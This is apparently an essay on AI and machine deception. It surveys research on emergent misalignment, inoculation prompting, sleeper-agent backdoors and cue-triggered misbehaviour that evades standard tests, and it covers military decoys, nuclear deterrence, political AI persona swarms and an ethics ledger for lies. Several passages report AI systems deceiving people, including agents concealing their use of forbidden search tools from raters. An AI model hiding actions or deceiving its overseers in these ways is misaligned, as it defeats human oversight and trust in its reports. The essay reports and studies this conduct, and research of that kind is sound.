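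Cicero's allies were also its rivals in a game that rewards well-timed betrayal, and the survey describes no false message from Cicero to Meta. The case is therefore more relevant to coalitions, whose members' interests only partly overlap, than to a commander's own swarm. But it does show that training for honesty can fail when deception helps a system win. Unlike a poker program, a program that can converse can say false things about anything, and Cicero's story about the girlfriend was unrelated to any move on the board.

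### Training a language model on games of deception

The closest experiment to the commander's problem comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, they trained small language models on three games with hidden roles. In one, Werewolves, two players secretly kill villagers by night and pose as villagers by day. A model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, then learned from its own wins and losses. The win rate of Qwen3-4B, the main model in the experiment, rose from 33 to 81 per cent against a much stronger opponent.

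Reward training made the model more open in one role and more misleading in another. When it played the seer, a villager who can secretly check whether another player is a werewolf, it disclosed the results in 63 per cent of cases, up from 35 per cent. When it played on the werewolves' side, the share of its speeches that accused someone it knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 34 per cent. This is encouraging for a commander, because one model learned both habits and used each where the game rewarded it.

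He and colleagues also tested the model outside the games, in conversations where an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. Before any training, it told outright falsehoods in 62 per cent of them. This fell to 47 per cent after the imitation stage and to 31 per cent after the longest reward training. But over the reward stage, the share of partial lies, where the model concealed something or gave an evasive answer, rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

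Training on these games therefore changed the kind of deception more than the amount. Inside the games, too, hidden players told fewer lies that could be disproved from the record. This is a mixed result for a commander, because omissions are harder to detect than false statements. The model was also so dishonest at the start that it could hardly have become more so, and a more honest model might respond differently to the training.

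Skill at deceiving in a game seems to be a poor guide to honesty elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares 12 models' success as impostors in a game with their honesty scores on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. Over 1,152 games, a score ten points higher was associated with about 8 per cent lower odds of winning as the impostor. This association could easily be due to chance, although the data don't rule out a moderate link.

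A builder may not need to train for deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, agents in eight areas of customer service had a business reason to lie but no instruction to do so. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied in most areas, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B lied much more widely. Opus 4.8 also designed the lures in the network tests by Roh and colleagues, so it evidently could plan deceptions on instruction without lying freely whenever it had an incentive to. But these were separate experiments, and neither measured how truthfully the model reported to the defenders it was helping.

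### How a bad habit can spread

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can change the model's behavior well beyond those examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One interpretation is that the model learns to play a generally malicious assistant, because such a character would give someone insecure code.

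The starting point can also be reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it instead of doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that such shortcuts can generalise into deception and attempts to get around oversight. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied the problem in Anthropic's reinforcement learning and found that one remedy, described below, substantially reduced the misalignment.

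Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied honesty specifically in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either sound or faulty answers in a single field, then gave it parts of the MASK test, where a higher score means more honest answers under pressure.

| Field of the training answers | Part of the test | Score after sound answers | Score after faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
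| Mathematics | Providing facts | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Medicine | Providing facts | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Computer code | Disinformation | 71.2 | 36.8 |

These drops are large given that none of the training concerned lying under pressure. But training on faulty mathematics did not lower honesty on the disinformation questions. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues mixed faulty medical answers into ordinary training data. When faulty answers made up 1 per cent of the data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty fell by a quarter compared with the original model, while Llama's fell by only 8 per cent. On a second test, Llama deceived slightly less often with 5 per cent faulty data than with none.

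Larger models are affected too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice lowered its MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers reversed this by adjusting the model's internal activity in a direction that had corresponded to honesty in the original model. One version of the method raised the score to 79.4 per cent, higher than before the training. The model still gave misaligned answers to 24.2 per cent of general questions, compared with 40.7 per cent without the adjustment and none before the training.

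The damage may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the damage varies between questions, and that a model's internal response to a question before the bad training helps predict how it will answer afterwards. An army could use this kind of measurement to choose which reports to test most heavily.

In nearly all of these experiments, however, the model learned to harm the person it was supposed to help, whereas a decoy misleads an opponent on the instructions of the people it serves. If models draw conclusions about their own character from their training, the two kinds of training could have different effects. A comparison by Betley and colleagues suggests this. They trained some models on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and those models showed no broad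 misalignment in the original tests.

### Telling the model that the behaviour is wanted

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a method. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to every training example, and remove it when the model is used. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

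The same approach works against emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave far fewer misaligned answers afterwards if the training examples had included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction also worked for data sets of reward hacking and odd artistic preferences. Tan and colleagues think that it makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. The instruction has to describe the behaviour. One that mentioned writing code, but not errors in it, did not help.

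A swarm could likewise be told explicitly during training that its false signals are meant for the enemy and that its commander has ordered them. This seems worth doing, since it takes little extra effort. But although inoculation prevented the wider damage, the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so a swarm might need some other restraint to keep it from sending decoy signals at the wrong time. Tan and colleagues also tested the method only on models learning from examples. A swarm would probably learn from rewards, and the evidence that the method helps in that case comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues.

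### Honest in tests, dishonest in battle

Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies, including this one, can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Their models gave normal answers to standard test questions, such as how to make money quickly. The misalignment returned when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training data, for example by asking for answers formatted as a computer program. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

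| Model and training | Standard questions | Questions that resemble the bad training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary examples | Near 0 | 0.4% |

The third row makes the comparison by Betley and colleagues less reassuring. A legitimate reason for the code did not prevent the problem in GPT-4.1 when the question included a similar reason, though GPT-4o showed almost no such effect after the same training. In the last row, training on enough ordinary conversation afterwards removed nearly all of the problem.

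In one experiment especially relevant to confined deception, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". They then trained it on its own wrong answers, with the instruction attached. Under the same instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 11.6 per cent of non-trivia questions, which it had been told to answer truthfully. The figure was 21.6 per cent when the wrong answers came from a different model. When a similar instruction asked for right answers instead, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned ones.

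This problem is more serious for a swarm than for a chatbot. Most chatbot users never type anything that resembles the chatbot's bad training data, but a swarm trained to deceive an enemy meets the conditions of its training, enemy signals and orders to deceive, in every battle. That is also when its commander most needs accurate reports.

Ordinary testing could miss the problem. If one test question in 1,000 happens to contain the cue, and the model misbehaves on 22.3 per cent of such questions and on no others, a test of 1,000 questions has about an 80 per cent chance of finding nothing. The 59 clean missions in the earlier calculation would be weak evidence of honesty if they took place on a range with no enemy to deceive. Testers should ask the system for reports during simulated deceptions and compare them with what happened.

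It may also be possible to identify risky conditions from a model's internal states. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no instruction and 48.1 per cent with the original one. Indirect instructions, such as requests for unusual tips, also brought back some of the behaviour.

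Kwon and colleagues then compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state during the bad training. The closer the two were, the more misaligned answers the instruction produced, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity in the instructions' wording was a weaker predictor (0.67 and 0.51). A developer could use the same comparison of internal states to see which battlefield messages put a swarm's model into the state it was in while learning to deceive. The results are only correlations, though, and cover two versions of one model.

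### After the sleeper agents

In a well-known 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", language models that behaved safely in ordinary use but harmfully when a particular trigger appeared. This planted deception survived safety training. The experiment did not measure how likely a model is to develop such deception by itself.

Later work suggests the danger is more ordinary and easier to treat. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, mixing good and bad training data produced models that misbehaved in response to particular cues, even though nobody had chosen a secret trigger. In one case, a fifth of the training set was poisonous recipes for fish dishes, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After training on this mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

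Tan and colleagues found a way to weaken some triggers during training. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a secret marker and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. If the training instruction said that the assistant was malicious only when an unusual marker appeared, the marker later had much less effect, even if the instruction didn't identify it. This could help a developer who suspects that someone has tampered with the training data, but it can't help with a finished model from an unknown supplier.

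*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions how informative models like these are. A model that researchers have trained to misbehave on cue may have learned only a reflex, with little of the planning that people usually mean by deception. Researchers who find or remove the reflex might then learn little about a system that works out for itself when to deceive. The distinction matters less to a commander, because a false report is just as misleading when it comes from a reflex.

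### When false reports earn rewards

A system can also learn to mislead its own side without being trained against an enemy. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) studied AI agents on three tasks in which raters could not see everything the agents did. In one, agents used forbidden search tools and did not disclose it. Reinforcement learning for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100 per cent in all three, because hidden actions helped the agents succeed and the raters could not penalise what they did not see.

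This is probably a greater danger to a commander than any habit that spreads from decoy training. An officer who rates a swarm by its own account of a mission rewards it for reporting success. As with the Lausanne robots' signals, the behaviour depends on what the scoring rewards. The same paper proposes a training method that cut deception to near zero in all three tasks without reducing real success. In the role-playing task, the agents admitted their errors even though raters gave them lower scores for it.

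A commander could also assign the reporting to a separate model that has never been trained on deception, and score it only on how well its reports match independent records. That would restore some of the confinement that makes poker programs safe. But the reporting model needs direct access to the drones' sensors. If it gets all its information from the deceiving system, it may repeat that system's false reports without detecting that they are false.

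## What does machine deception cost people outside the contest?

Machine deception can harm people who have no part in the contest, unlike a commander who receives a false report from a swarm he chose to use. They may live in a city that comes under attack after a false alarm, or find that nobody believes their true messages any more.

### How a deception could start a war

For decades, American planners expected better sensors and computers to show them everything on the battlefield. RAND Corporation researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that AI may instead give the advantage to whoever is hiding. An army knows its own forces, so it can model how they look to a sensor and design disguises accordingly. Its opponent has to work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Geist and Blumenthal expect software to plan such disguises automatically, and call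 this software "fog of war machines".

One technique trains two programs against each other. A generator makes fake examples, a discriminator classifies examples as real or fake, and each improves in response to the other. The technique was already producing photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal suggest that it could also imitate the sensor signature of a military target. An army could add fake traces to its genuine radio traffic, so that the opponent never gets a sample of only genuine traffic for comparison.

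If such methods work, states may no longer be able to judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world" in which governments spend more on surveillance and wear out their forces by keeping them ready. Two rivals who sincerely wanted to build trust would struggle, because each would have to consider whether the other had staged what it revealed.

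An example with invented numbers shows one way an unwanted war could begin, which the commentary doesn't describe. Suppose a government in a crisis puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. Its sensors then detect a pattern of radio traffic and vehicle movements that always precedes an attack. If the pattern appears once in 1,000 times when no attack is coming, the chance of an attack rises to 91 per cent. But if the rival has begun to imitate the pattern as a diversion, so that it appears one time in ten when no attack is coming, the chance is only 9 per cent. A government that hasn't noticed the change will still act on the higher figure, and may strike first at a rival that only wanted to distract it.

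False alarms have come close to causing a nuclear war without any deception. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that in 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A deliberate false signal could force another officer to make the same choice. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might be able to spoof early-warning software that uses AI, and that such software would have to learn from simulated attacks. An officer who relies on the software may also be less ready than Petrov to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

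### When doubt keeps the peace

Doubt can also prevent an attack. Nuclear deterrence depends largely on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Suppose a country has 20 mobile missile launchers and an attacker will strike only if it can destroy them all. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and hitting each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 20 is 82 per cent. If the chance for each launcher is 95 per cent, the chance of destroying them all falls to 36 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is about 1 per cent. Decoys and false signals can therefore make a first strike look too risky even if they don't fool the attacker often.

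Geist developed this argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains why more sensors may not remove the doubt. Some of the data will be wrong, and analysts need a theory of which data to ignore, which they can't get from the same unreliable data. Analysts also have to check that each new item is consistent with all the others, and the computing power this takes can grow faster than anyone can supply it. Lin points out that this second difficulty applies to the worst cases, so ordinary battles may be easier to interpret, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

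His more practical point is that a state would respond if its missiles became easier to find. It could test decoys and other countermeasures against simulated attacks on its own forces, while the attacker would have to guess which ones it had used. Horowitz likewise thinks a country that hid its mobile launchers could make attacking them risky enough that the attacker would hesitate.

Whether a deception deters or provokes depends on the false belief it produces. Hiding launchers makes an attacker less confident that a first strike would succeed, while faking preparations for an attack makes a rival more afraid to wait. Some deceptions could do both. Sixty fake launchers may protect 20 real ones, but a neighbour that counts 80 may think it faces a build-up and buy more missiles.

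Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes Geist's idea of deliberately creating situations that have several plausible interpretations. The reviewer thinks developing technologies may increase instability. Instability is a particular danger if one of the interpretations is an attack.

Horowitz finds no empirical evidence that could settle the dispute about AI and nuclear stability. He expects states confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems. If he is right, deception that protects those forces might also reduce the temptation to automate early warning. He also proposes an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But governments would have to believe the information they received, and Geist and Blumenthal expect that to become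 harder.

### An arms race that honest people pay for

Deception gives people a reason to get better at detecting it, which in turn gives deceivers a reason to improve. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated how deception affects a society that shares knowledge. They treated knowledge as a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they contributed to it.

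In each round of the game, five of the 100 agents each choose whether to pay one unit into a pool, which is then tripled and shared equally among the five. If all five pay, each makes a profit of 2. If one only pretends to pay, the deceiver makes 2.4 and the other four make 1.4 each. Compared with everyone paying, the deceiver gains 0.4 and the honest agents lose a combined 2.4.

Other agents free-ride openly, stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff, or pay to punish open free-riders. Only interrogators can catch deceivers. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. Each simulation began with only open free-riders and lasted 100,000 rounds, and the team ran each version 1,000 times. The table shows the average share of agents that ended up contributing, including those that also punished or interrogated. The rest free-rode or stayed out.

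| Who polices the society | Weaker copying | Strong copying |
|---|---|---|
| Punishers, with no deceivers in the game | 99% | 99% |
| Punishers, with deceivers | 19% | 20% |
| Interrogators and a central body of punishers | 19% | 19% |
| Interrogators and individual punishers | 20% | 20% |
| A central body that punishes and interrogates | 14% | 13% |
| Individuals who punish and interrogate | 28% | 77% |

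In the second row, deceivers made up only about 30 per cent of the population. Another 32 per cent free-rode openly and 19 per cent stayed out. Deception did damage beyond the deceivers' own cheating, because punishers could no longer keep open free-riding down.

Checking for deception also costs a lot, and most of the effort goes on honest agents. With Sarkadi and colleagues' main settings, the cost to an interrogator who deals with *h* honest agents and *d* deceivers is proportional to

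0.25*d* + 0.5(*h* + *d*).

The first term covers punishing the deceivers it catches, and the second covers checking every agent. With 50 honest agents and 10 deceivers, the total is 32.5, of which 25 goes to checking the honest agents.

The recovery to 77 per cent is close to a best case, because it requires agents that always switch to a strategy with a higher payoff as soon as they compare it with their own. The simulations also assume that agents care only about their own payoff, that the costs of deceiving and checking are fixed, and that all deceivers are equally skilled. When the team raised that skill to the maximum, deception won even in the best-policed society. But this follows almost directly from the equations, in which a perfectly skilled deceiver has no cost of deceiving and is never caught.

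Higher penalties were not a practical remedy for the central body. They began to restore cooperation only when the penalty for deception exceeded 800 times an agent's contribution, compared with 0.8 times in the main runs. Raising the tax that paid for punishers made matters worse when nobody checked for deception, because honest agents paid more and deceivers did not.

These simulations show the damage from deception more than the arms race itself, because neither side invents better methods. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) comes closer to showing the race by giving agents different depths of reasoning about one another. One agent might consider what its opponent believes, while a deeper one considers what its opponent thinks the agent believes. Investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them, so each side had to keep outdoing the other. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024)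 proposes that an agent that can't keep up could look for anomalies in its opponent's behaviour without working out the opponent's plan. The deceiver could counter this by learning to behave normally.

Making AI agents less deceptive would spare everyone some of this effort, but the results so far are uneven. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception*, agents guided towards honesty decided to stop deceiving about 90 per cent of the time when they ran on the language model Qwen, but 60 per cent of the time when they ran on Kimi, another model. The Kimi agents still chose deception about 30 per cent of the time.

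Reputation systems are another possible way to limit deception. Sarkadi and colleagues cite Silk Road, an illegal online market where users could compare what sellers had promised with what they delivered, and earned rewards for exposing bad sellers. The system worked well enough to make Silk Road the leading site for drug dealing. Honest information within a group can therefore still harm people outside it.

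### How false signals devalue true ones

When someone forges a message, the doubt it casts on genuine messages harms the people who sent them rather than the forger. Suppose a charity receives 1,000 genuine appeals for help and 50 false ones from a fraudster. The staff can't tell them apart without checking, so they spend ten minutes on each. This takes 175 hours, and about 167 of those go on genuine appeals, whose senders have to wait longer for help.

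The fraudster has no reason to take this into account. He profits as long as *g* > *k*, where *g* is his gain and *k* is what the forgery costs him. Everyone together is better off only if

*g* > *k* + *m* + *ne*,

where *m* is the loss to the people he deceives and *e* is the average cost to each of *n* honest senders. Economists call a cost like *ne* an externality. It can be large even if each honest sender loses very little.

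Suspicion can also make honest signals less useful. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* simulates a buyer whose choices reveal its preferences to a seller. In the journal version, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), buyers learned to make choices that revealed less, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore those choices. An honest buyer would presumably struggle to communicate its preferences to such a seller. *Between prudence and paranoia* reports that agents in a repeated bargaining game became paranoid and lost both trust and reward if they reasoned too deeply about their opponents.

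Sarkadi and colleagues note from earlier simulations that a very sceptical listener may draw a false conclusion even from a true message. They warn that AI lie detectors that rely on outward signs could repeat the mistake of Othello, who accuses his wife of infidelity and takes her desperation at not being believed as proof of guilt.

In war, the harm to bystanders depends on which signal the deceiver imitates. A fake howitzer makes drone crews doubt the next howitzer they see, which does civilians little harm. The recorded voices near Lyptsi could do more, because a soldier who has learned that voices may come from a loudspeaker might ignore a wounded villager calling for help. The law protects a few signals, such as the white flag, but not an ordinary human voice.

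Deception may limit itself to some extent. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* cites a standard result of signalling theory, that dishonesty can exist only where there is also honesty. But as with the bluffing robots, no single deceiver gains by stopping while the signal still works, so the signal can stop working for honest senders too.

In the simulations of *Information-theoretic models of deception*, even a very small group of deceivers that appeared only briefly could shift a population from cooperation towards exploitation. Whether deceivers could establish themselves depended heavily on how burdensome deception was for them. Measures that make forgery harder should therefore protect trust, while AI that makes forgery easier weakens it.

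### From military research to civil use

The US Navy funded research by Arkin's group on robots that hide, patrol like squirrels and bluff in mobs. Arkin defended a role for such deception in war by quoting Machiavelli, who called deceit detestable in everything else but honourable in war. He also warned that "leakage" of the ideas and results outside the military could raise significant ethical concerns, and urged further discussion of their risks and benefits.

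This concern is plausible because the method works the same way outside war. The hiding robot questioned the seeker before laying a false trail, and a sales program could similarly ask a customer a few questions before choosing a misleading offer. Unlike an enemy soldier, the customer would have no reason to expect deception.

But Arkin gave no example of such leakage, and methods can also move from civil to military use. The technique Geist and Blumenthal wanted to use to fake sensor signatures was already being used to make fake portraits. El and Zou's models learned to mislead simulated customers and voters through ordinary training to win sales and votes. Keeping military research secret would therefore probably do little to prevent civil misuse, since people who want to deceive can already use general-purpose language models.

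### Swarms of political personas

The civil counterpart of Roff's battlefield swarm may be a network of false people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a paper that Science published in 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories,
- work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
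- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can operate across several platforms.

Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeat the same material on a fixed schedule, which makes them easier to detect. A swarm of AI personas could instead give each account its own slang, posting times and opinions. The personas could create a false impression of agreement, much as the shills misled robots by making a movement look popular.

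A simple calculation shows why this might persuade people. Suppose an undecided reader sees five strangers support a claim and assumes that each judged it independently and is right 60 per cent of the time. Each stranger's support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so all five raise the odds from even to about 7.6 to 1, and the reader becomes 88 per cent sure. But if one operator controls all five, they provide at most one opinion, and the reader should be no more than 60 per cent sure. Schroeder and colleagues worry that people will also pass on such claims, which adds real supporters to the fake ones.

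The campaigns researchers have observed so far fall well short of this. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used people to run a deceptive campaign on Twitter. Only 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models.

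In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a follow-up on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and AI supplying translation, variety and volume.

Measurements of AI-assisted propaganda are also limited. In one state-backed campaign, the use of AI coincided with a larger output of articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Other experiments indicate that small, freely available models running on ordinary computers can make it faster and cheaper to write short political posts in the voices of different personas. Nobody has yet tested these models in a coordinated real-world campaign. The results suggest that propaganda is becoming cheaper to produce, but they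 don't show that groups of AI personas change how people vote.

The more alarming claims in the Science paper are forecasts. They include one operator running thousands of personas, swarms testing millions of small variations in a message, and coordinated harassment that drives journalists and politicians out of public life. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

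The 2016 result is only weak reassurance. Schroeder and colleagues point out that human labour limited that campaign, and that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. But the campaign had trouble reaching new people, and producing more text wouldn't solve that by itself. A swarm would have to gain acceptance in communities the earlier campaign never reached.

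Some of the people affected may never use social media. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region were online in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. This limits a swarm's direct reach, but journalists, officials and religious leaders are more likely to be online and may repeat a false consensus on air or in person. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that a correction posted online may not reach people who heard the claim from those sources.

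Defences can also burden people who have deceived no one. Platforms could require proof that each user is human, but millions of people online lack identity documents, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. The Science paper suggests letting verified users post anonymously. Publicly exposing a swarm may even help its operator, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to distrust real ones.

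People may limit the harm by turning to accountable news outlets or smaller groups, and platforms have a commercial reason to act if users start to leave. But fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, so platforms may prefer to keep the problem tolerable rather than eliminate it.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend monitoring platforms for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. This would avoid giving anyone the power to decide what is true, but real political movements coordinate too. If thousands of people post the same demand on the evening of a protest, a detector may wrongly flag them as a swarm, and opponents can use the error to dismiss them as bots.

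## How can benefit and risk be weighed for a particular system?

Judging whether a particular system should deceive starts with identifying who gains and who loses. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2011) classify lies by how they change what the liar and the other person receive. The table uses the category names from *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, which reviews experiments on the subject. "Pareto" refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that leave nobody worse off.

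| | The other person gains | The other person loses |
|---|---|---|
| The liar gains | Pareto white lie | Selfish black lie |
| The liar loses | Altruistic white lie | Spiteful black lie |

Classifying a lie this way doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. A decoy that saves an aircraft and makes the enemy waste a missile is a selfish black lie, and the law of war allows it. A comforting lie that calms a patient and saves her care home an hour of staff time is a Pareto white lie, but she might still object to it.

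The classification also depends on how the other person responds. In Erat and Gneezy's test of Pareto white lies, a sender knew that a die had come up 2 and reported a number to a receiver. Each of them got 20 dollars if the receiver then chose 2 and 30 dollars if the receiver chose any other number, but only the sender knew this. Thirty-five per cent of senders reported the 2, and Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people avoid lying even when a lie would help everyone.

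In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated the test with 106 senders, 32 of whom told the truth. But 24 of those 32 expected the receiver to pick a different number, so they thought the truth would earn both players more. He then ran two experiments in which senders could be fairly sure that receivers would follow their message, and found no evidence that people avoid lying simply because it is lying. A machine's builders face a similar difficulty, because a true signal can mislead an opponent who expects a lie. The builders have to predict the opponent's response before they can say who gains.

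### What the classification leaves out

The table can include only two parties. When an air-defence crew shoots down a decoy drone, the table can show the crew's loss alongside the air force's gain, but not the harm to a village where the debris falls.

It also treats each lie as a single event. Suppose that Maria, the widow with dementia, has a 2 per cent chance each evening of realising that her robot's story about her husband is false. Over 90 evenings, she has an 84 per cent chance of realising it at least once. Repetition can also change the deceiver. A review in The New York Review of Books of the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on lying describes how people can usually justify certain small lies one by one, yet gradually come to accept practices that look dangerous on reflection.

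Finally, the table leaves out what happens if someone discovers the lie. People usually trust a liar less after discovering the lie, but not always. In experiments by Levine and Schweitzer (2015), people entrusted more money to someone who had told a lie to help others, and the liar's intentions mattered far more than the deception. These results concern trust in a person's goodwill. A patient also needs to trust what her robot tells her about her medicine, and a kind lie could damage that trust even if she still thinks the robot means well.

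### A ledger with a line for each party

The ledger below adds these missing items. It is an original device for organising a judgement, and it has no experimental support of its own. The net value of a deceptive system to one party is

*V* = (1 − *d*)*g* − *dl* − *sc*,

where

- *d* is the chance that someone discovers the deception,
- *g* is what the party gains if the deception holds, compared with the best honest option,
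- *l* is what the party loses if someone discovers it, by the same comparison,
- *s* is the chance that the system deceives the wrong mark, and
- *c* is what that mistake costs the party.

If the party suffers when the deception works, *g* is negative. The last term has a precedent in computer security, where *Planning Cost-Effective Deceptive Resource Denial* considers the harm a deception can do to legitimate users who happen to look suspicious.

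Suppose an online pharmacy uses a router like the one Roh and colleagues tested, which sends suspected attackers to a fake copy of the website. Each customer places one order a year. If the router mistakes a customer for an attacker, the order goes to the fake site and the medicine never arrives. "Discovery" here means attackers learn to recognise the deception. All the numbers in the table are invented, and amounts are in euros per customer per year.

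| Party | *d* | *g* | *l* | *s* | *c* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.001 | 50 | 3.15 |
| Customer | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.90 |
| Attackers | 0.3 | −7 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | −4.90 |

On these figures, both the pharmacy and its customers are better off with the router. Customers become worse off if *s* rises above 1.4/500, or 0.0028. At 0.003, the average customer loses 10 cents a year. The pharmacy still gains €3.05, so it would see little sign of the problem in its own accounts. The chance of discovery matters less, since it would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.75 to reverse the customers' result.

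The published tests can't show whether *s* is above or below the limit. Roh and colleagues' harmless visitor never reached the fake site in 117 runs, but an error rate as high as 2.5 per cent, about nine times the limit of 0.28 per cent in this example, could plausibly produce the same result. The pharmacy would need about 1,070 error-free visits by realistic customers to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below the limit.

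### Why the values should stay separate

The three values in the table add up to −0.85, which suggests that the pharmacy should do without the router. The total is negative only because it counts the attackers' lost loot as a harm like any other, though most people would say that thieves have no claim to it.

Leaving out the attackers doesn't solve the problem. If *s* is 0.003, 30 of every 10,000 customers don't get their medicine, yet the pharmacy's gain and the average customer's loss still add up to a net gain of €2.95. The pharmacy gains enough to compensate those customers, but the total doesn't show whether it will. If one of them dies, the loss can't be measured in euros.

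Requiring every party to benefit overall, however, would be too strict, because hardly any deception would pass. A bystander who gains nothing from a deception has a *g* of zero, so even a tiny chance of a harmful mistake makes the value negative for them. The ledger can show who bears a loss and how large it might be, but deciding whether they should have to bear it requires other tests.

### Is there an honest alternative?

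Bok's book *Lying* (1978) proposes a procedure for deciding when a lie is justified. Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* explains that Bok starts from a strong presumption against lying. Everyone benefits when most people tell the truth, and a liar enjoys that benefit without contributing to it. A person tempted to lie should therefore first look for a truthful alternative. Stein's *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* gives counsellors the same advice and treats lying as a last resort.

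A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would choose the honest option if it does at least as much good as deception. The ledger includes this comparison by measuring *g* relative to the best honest option. Someone who follows Immanuel Kant's strict view of lying would choose the honest option even when it does less good, because Kant held that the duty not to lie doesn't depend on the consequences.

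Kant's rule against lying is harder to apply to machines that make no statements. Fullinwider points out that moralists have never claimed all deception is wrong, though some have claimed all lying is. His example is a doctor who truthfully tells a patient that the final test results will arrive tomorrow, but hides the bad preliminary signs behind a cheerful manner. A plywood tank also deceives without saying anything. A Kantian could still ask whether the deception treats the person deceived merely as a tool, but that test gives less definite answers than a ban on false statements does.

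*The ethics of deception in cyberspace* takes a utilitarian approach, a form of consequentialism that considers the net benefit to society. It finds Kantian rules difficult to apply in general but helpful on specific issues. Using both in this way seems reasonable for machines too. For example, it is natural to choose the number of decoys by weighing the consequences, but a fixed rule is better for signals that no decoy may copy.

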